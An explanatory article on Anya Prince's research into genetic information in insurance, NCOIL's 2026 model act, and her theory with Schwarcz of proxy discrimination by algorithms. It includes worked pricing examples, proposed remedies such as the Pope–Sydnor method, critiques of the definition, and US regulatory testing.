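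Requiring actuarial justification restricts insurers least, since it permits rational discrimination. Prince counts at least nine states with such laws, and notes that in the four years before the letter, legislators in a third of them introduced bills to strengthen the protection. Prince expects people to be just as dissatisfied with a model act that merely confirms existing practice.

In February 2026 Prince and Theresa Eckel, a law student at Iowa, published "Genetic information in insurance: Guiding questions for state regulation" in *Science*. The article proposes questions for lawmakers to consider when they write laws on insurers' use of genetic information. According to the University of Iowa College of Law, the two argue that states need clearer and stronger rules for life, disability and long-term care insurers.

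### What NCOIL decided

Representative Brenda Carter of Michigan sponsored the model act, which largely follows a Tennessee law. NCOIL's life insurance committee began discussing the subject in April 2025 and heard from Prince and Deborah VanDommelen of ACLI in November (NCOIL, 2025). At the February 2026 meeting, Meixner said the ALS Association would give the model a D.

By then the disagreement was largely about who bore the burden of proof. Carter had not seen enough evidence to justify a ban. Meixner and Schlager wanted to restrict insurers first and relax the rules later if they proved unnecessary, because they thought it would be very hard to take the information away from insurers once a law had confirmed their right to it.

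The committee sided with Carter and adopted the model without objection on April 17, 2026 (NCOIL, *Life Insurance & Financial Planning Committee Draft Minutes*, 2026). Carter told the members that it "essentially codifies" current practice; Prince had criticised it for doing so. Senator Tim McGough of New Hampshire wanted to remove the clause on medical records because he feared for the daughters and granddaughters of women with breast cancer, but he could not propose an amendment because he was not on the committee. Two days later, NCOIL's leadership ratified the model as part of a list of routine business (NCOIL, *Executive Committee Draft Minutes*, 2026).

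A model act has no force until a state passes it, and states may change or ignore it. Several legislatures were already considering stricter rules in early 2026. The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 7861* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026) would stop life, disability and long-term care insurers from denying cover or varying premiums because of genetic information. Their wording is close to what Prince and Meixner had asked NCOIL to adopt.

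## How did this work lead to a theory of proxy discrimination by algorithms?

GINA stops health insurers and employers from using family history as well as genetic test results. Otherwise, an employer who could not ask about a colon cancer gene could ask how many of an applicant's relatives had had colon cancer. Congress could foresee that substitute because the link between family history and genes is obvious. But an algorithm that learns from a lot of personal data may find substitutes that nobody thought to list, such as a pattern in what people buy, watch and visit. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use GINA as a leading example of a weakness in laws that forbid firms to use a trait even when it predicts something they legitimately want to know.

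Daniel Schwarcz, a specialist in insurance regulation, had already tested for this kind of substitution. Many car insurers charge customers with poor credit more, because credit scores predict claims. Critics suspected that the scores worked by picking out people on low incomes, who might claim for small losses that richer people would pay themselves. In 2017 Schwarcz, Darcy Steeg Morris and Joshua Teitelbaum checked this at one insurer and found that the scores did not stand in for income. Tschantz explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that the team compared how much weight a model gave to a factor such as the credit score when the data included income and when it didn't. If the weight barely changes, the score must predict claims for some reason other than income.

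### The definition and a worked case

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group (disparate impact) and is useful to the firm at least partly because it has that effect. The second condition is met if the firm means to discriminate, as when banks and insurers that could no longer openly consider race refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods (redlining). It is also met if the protected trait predicts something the firm legitimately cares about and no other data capture that information more directly. In that case, the firm may not know that it is discriminating by proxy.

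Their main example is a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to BRCA testing for African Americans. Members are relatively likely to come from families with cancer-related BRCA variants, so membership predicts claims because it stands in for genes. The higher price presumably also falls mostly on Black applicants, but the authors don't think membership stands in for race. It would predict claims equally well in a model that already included race, if factors such as income and access to health care explain the racial gap in life expectancy.

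An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an insurer that may not use genetic information. A hundred of them carry a genetic variant and will cost the insurer $300 each on average, while the others will average $100. An online group has 100 of the applicants as members, 60 of them carriers. An algorithm that sets prices using only group membership will charge members $220 and everyone else about $109. Carriers then pay about $176 on average and non-carriers about $114, although the insurer has never seen a genetic test result.

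If the data also include carrier status, group membership no longer helps predict cost, because carriers cost $300 and everyone else costs $100 whether or not they belong to the group. Membership had predicted cost only because it was linked to the variant. Pricing by membership is worst for the 40 members who do not carry the variant, since they pay $220 for a risk of $100.

### Three routes from a trait to a prediction

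Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination causal when the forbidden trait itself causes the outcome. For example, people whose HTT gene has more than a certain number of repeats will essentially always develop Huntington's disease, and no other fact about them improves the prediction. An algorithm without the genetic test result could use visits to a support group's website instead.

In the opaque kind, the trait predicts the outcome for reasons that nobody can yet measure well. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men, partly because they drive more carefully, but most insurers have little direct data on how carefully people drive. If the law forbids them to use sex, their algorithms will tend to rely on substitutes for it. That could change as more cars carry devices that record sudden stops.

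Indirect proxy discrimination arises when a protected trait only roughly predicts a fact that the firm could have collected. Suppose a job requires tall people and the employer's data leave out height. Sex predicts height and Netflix viewing predicts sex, so an algorithm may favour applicants with typically male viewing habits. If the employer adds height to the data, viewing habits no longer improve the algorithm's predictions.

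The authors consider causal and opaque proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" once a law forbids using the trait. A learning algorithm keeps any pattern that improves its predictions. If the trait contains information that nothing else measures more directly, the algorithm will recover some of it from data correlated with the trait, and larger datasets contain more such correlations. In practice the three kinds overlap. Women outlive men partly because of hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because of habits such as smoking, which an insurer can ask about.

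Prince and Schwarcz based this argument on how prediction works and did no experiment to test it. It applies only to traits that predict a good deal and are common enough for an algorithm to learn the pattern. Many genetic variants predict too little or are too rare. Prince had told insurers in 2018 that whole-genome sequencing would seldom find anything of interest to an underwriter, and where genes predict little about risk, an algorithm gains little by reconstructing them. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong for genetic information as a whole, though it may well be right for family history of a disease like Huntington's.

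### Why existing law misses it

Banning more substitutes doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm can use the next best one. That substitute may be a combination of location, web browsing and shopping data in which no single item looks suspicious, so a regulator who reads through the inputs will not notice it. New York and California have extended their definitions of race to cover hairstyles, which helps against a prejudiced manager, but an algorithm could still use purchases of hair products as a proxy for race.

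Prince and Schwarcz think such lists are of some use against discrimination by people. They cite a review of GINA's first ten years that found no case of an employer penalising someone over a genetic test result. Workers sued instead over family history or employers' collection of information, so the ban on obvious substitutes has mattered more in court than the ban on using test results.

Disparate impact law doesn't help under GINA, which excludes such lawsuits, or under most state insurance law. Where it does apply, as in employment, a firm can defend a harmful practice by showing that it serves a business necessity. A proxy by definition helps to predict something the firm legitimately wants to know, so the firm can usually use this defence. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, but one that predicts as well is hard to find. James Grimmelmann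 and Daniel Westreich argue that to use the business necessity defence, an employer should have to explain why its model predicts job performance, not merely show that it does.

The authors argue that proxy discrimination can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate, because laws against rational discrimination exist to prevent certain outcomes, whatever the firm's motive. A woman with a BRCA variant is no better off if an employer's software rejects her because of her shopping rather than her genes. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose 1997 article Tschantz discusses, are less sure. They think one reason to ban rational discrimination is that its open use reinforces contempt for a group, and a proxy that nobody has noticed can't do that. This is a fair point about race, but it applies less to genes, where the main aim is to let people take a test without being penalized for it later.

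### Four remedies and their costs

The most drastic remedy is to forbid every factor that a regulator has not approved. The Affordable Care Act does this for health insurance by letting premiums vary only with family size, area, age and smoking. California's Proposition 103 does something similar for car insurance. This remedy works because it leaves an algorithm very little to learn from, which is also its drawback. Insurers may still try to avoid ill people through their marketing or choice of benefits. The authors also doubt that many other markets would accept such a rule.

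Giving the algorithm more data can fix indirect proxy discrimination, as with height. But it also reduces people's privacy, and it probably makes the causal and opaque kinds worse by supplying better proxies.

Regulators could instead require firms to publish how protected groups fare, as US mortgage lenders already do for race, sex and income. These figures show a disparate impact but not its cause. They can still help regulators find likely cases of proxy discrimination. For example, if an employer that pays for its workers' health insurance hires far fewer people who have had genetic tests than a similar employer that doesn't pay for insurance, the first employer's algorithm deserves a closer look. Genetic data would be harder to publish safely than mortgage data.

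Finally, firms could be required to give a plausible causal explanation for the factors they use. Some life insurers analyse applicants' photographs. Stained teeth suggest smoking, which shortens life, but nobody can give a similar explanation for using a hairstyle. Some models use more than 70,000 variables, so the proposal would require explanations only for the most important. However, people can invent plausible explanations for many correlations, so much would depend on how sceptical the regulator was.

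### The Pope–Sydnor method

The fifth remedy, from a 2011 economics paper by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, changes the model itself. It starts by including the forbidden trait in the data. In the invented example, the model then estimates that a person costs $100, plus $200 for carrying the variant, plus nothing for belonging to the group. When the insurer sets prices, it replaces each person's carrier status with the population average, 10%, so everyone pays $100 + 0.1 × $200 = $120.

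| | Carriers in the group | Carriers outside it | Others in the group | Others outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 |
| Expected cost of each | $300 | $300 | $100 | $100 |
| Price by membership | $220 | $109 | $220 | $109 |
| Pope–Sydnor price | $120 | $120 | $120 | $120 |

In an example this small, the insurer could get the same result by ignoring the group. The method has an advantage when a factor has some predictive power of its own. If smokers cost $50 more than non-smokers with the same genes, the method keeps that $50 and removes only the part of smoking's apparent effect that comes from its correlation with the variant.

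Actuaries have reached much the same idea. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show that leaving a trait out of a model amounts to guessing it. The price for a group member is an average of the carrier's and non-carrier's costs, weighted by the chance that a member is a carrier, which gives 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $100 = $220. The "discrimination-free" price in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) uses the same weights for everybody, most naturally the shares of carriers and non-carriers in the whole portfolio, which again gives $120 (0.1 × $300 + 0.9 × $100).

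The main drawback is that someone has to collect the forbidden information. This is a particular problem for genetic information, because GINA restricts its collection as well as its use, so a health insurer could hardly apply the method to it without a change in the law. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) looks for a way to calculate such prices from privacy-protected data. Prince and Schwarcz also worry that a firm that learns how well a trait predicts will be tempted to use it, that courts may see the procedure itself as discrimination, and that regulators may lack the expertise to check it.

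A rival that still priced by membership could take non-members from the insurer charging $120 by offering them $109, so the rule would have to apply to every insurer. People who knew they were carriers would also find $120 a bargain, which raises the dispute over adverse selection in life insurance again.

### Objections to the definition

Tschantz compares many definitions of proxy discrimination and finds none clearly right. He classes Prince and Schwarcz's as one that requires a factor to be used because it reveals the trait, and he points out a weakness in the usual test for this. If everyone in the online group carried the variant and nobody else did, membership and carrier status would predict costs equally well. Some statistical methods would then give each half the weight, and others might give all of it to either one. An auditor could not tell from the data alone which was the proxy.

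More broadly, Tschantz objects that almost any factor is at least a weak proxy for something. A ban on proxies would then forbid nearly all classification, unless regulators defined the term so narrowly that it lost its ordinary meaning. He concludes that the concept is useful for naming a group of concerns but isn't enough to decide which factors to prohibit. This objection applies more strongly to lists of banned factors than to the Pope–Sydnor method, which needs no list because it adjusts the weight of every factor.

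Lindholm and colleagues raise a different problem. In their example, expected claims depend on one permitted fact that correlates with a protected trait. The trait adds nothing to the prediction, so pricing on that fact is not proxy discrimination. But the resulting price fails the three most popular statistical tests of fairness between groups, including the simplest, which requires prices to be unrelated to the trait. This result supports Prince and Schwarcz's distinction between proxy discrimination and disparate impact. It also means that their remedy can leave one group paying more than another, so it will not satisfy people who object to that difference.

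*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the lender Upstart, proposes to ignore why a factor is useful and test only how strongly it reveals membership in a protected group. Sharma objects that a definition tied to one prediction makes the same factor a proxy in one model and harmless in another. In the invented case, a carrier is 13.5 times as likely as a non-carrier to belong to the BRCA Facebook group, so most thresholds would classify membership as a proxy for carrier status. But the same test would probably also make it a proxy for race, which Prince and Schwarcz deny it is. The test also lets each firm choose its own threshold.

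Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for such variables and proposes comparing algorithms and favouring the one with the weakest total proxy power.

*Private Again* (2026) argues more optimistically that the problem may fade, because AI agents that shop on people's behalf will hide the signals that sellers' algorithms need. That might work with a retailer, but a life insurer can refuse to sell a policy until it knows who the applicant is and has seen the medical record.

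### What insurance regulators have done

Prince gave state legislators much the same two-part definition in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2020 presentation to NCOIL. This definition does not require intent. One limited to intentional substitution would cover redlining but miss nearly everything that Prince and Schwarcz fear from algorithms.

One of the slides has Facebook "likes" standing in for race in life insurance. Whether this conflicts with the BRCA example, as it appears to, depends on what else the insurer knows. Race may improve a model's predictions when its data on income and health care are poor, but would not if those data were better.

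In a January 2019 letter, New York's insurance regulator had already warned life insurers that using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality could amount to unfair discrimination, a position close to the causal remedy. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, report that companies in New York and Colorado must now show that their pricing does not discriminate against protected groups. The statistics the two states specify correspond to the questions of whether a factor acts as a proxy and whether groups with comparable risks pay the same, but neither state names the standard it is testing.

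Huang and Hooker tried both tests on quoted premiums from 34 Illinois car insurers. Premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in mainly minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risks. For the proxy test, they used Pope and Sydnor's comparison, measuring how far a factor's weight shifts when race is added to the model. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers, but it overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two models as independent, although both describe the same prices. After they corrected this, the shift was statistically significant at all 34 companies and large enough to exceed their threshold at 16 of them.

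The data cover zip codes rather than individual customers, and race is only estimated, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration rather than a judgment of any company. The results do suggest that proxy effects occur in real prices. They also mean that a regulator with a sound definition could still clear every insurer by using the wrong formula.

### Pregnancy and hiring

The theory applied beyond insurance from the start. Schwarcz (2021), in *Health-Based Proxy Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence, and Big Data*, examined its consequences for health, and Prince applied it to hiring in an opinion article for the health news site STAT on November 30, 2023. US law forbids employers to discriminate over pregnancy, but many employers would like to know who will take a long leave, and pregnancy predicts this. An algorithm trained to find employees who will stay at work may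 therefore favour people who seem unlikely to become pregnant.

Prince argued in an article quoted by Skadden Fellowships' *Anya Prince Reports on Pregnancy Discrimination and the Rise of AI* (2024) that US privacy law leaves a vast amount of data on reproductive health unprotected, "making proxy pregnancy discrimination essentially inevitable". Better privacy law would remove the most revealing data, such as records from a period-tracking app, but the reasoning of the 2020 article implies that an algorithm could then use weaker clues in what people buy and where they go.

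European law may offer a more direct route. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the European Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as sex discrimination in *Dekker* (1990) because pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked. That reasoning fits an algorithm that uses pregnancy itself, but it is harder to apply to one that uses shopping history, since many people who buy vitamins are not pregnant.
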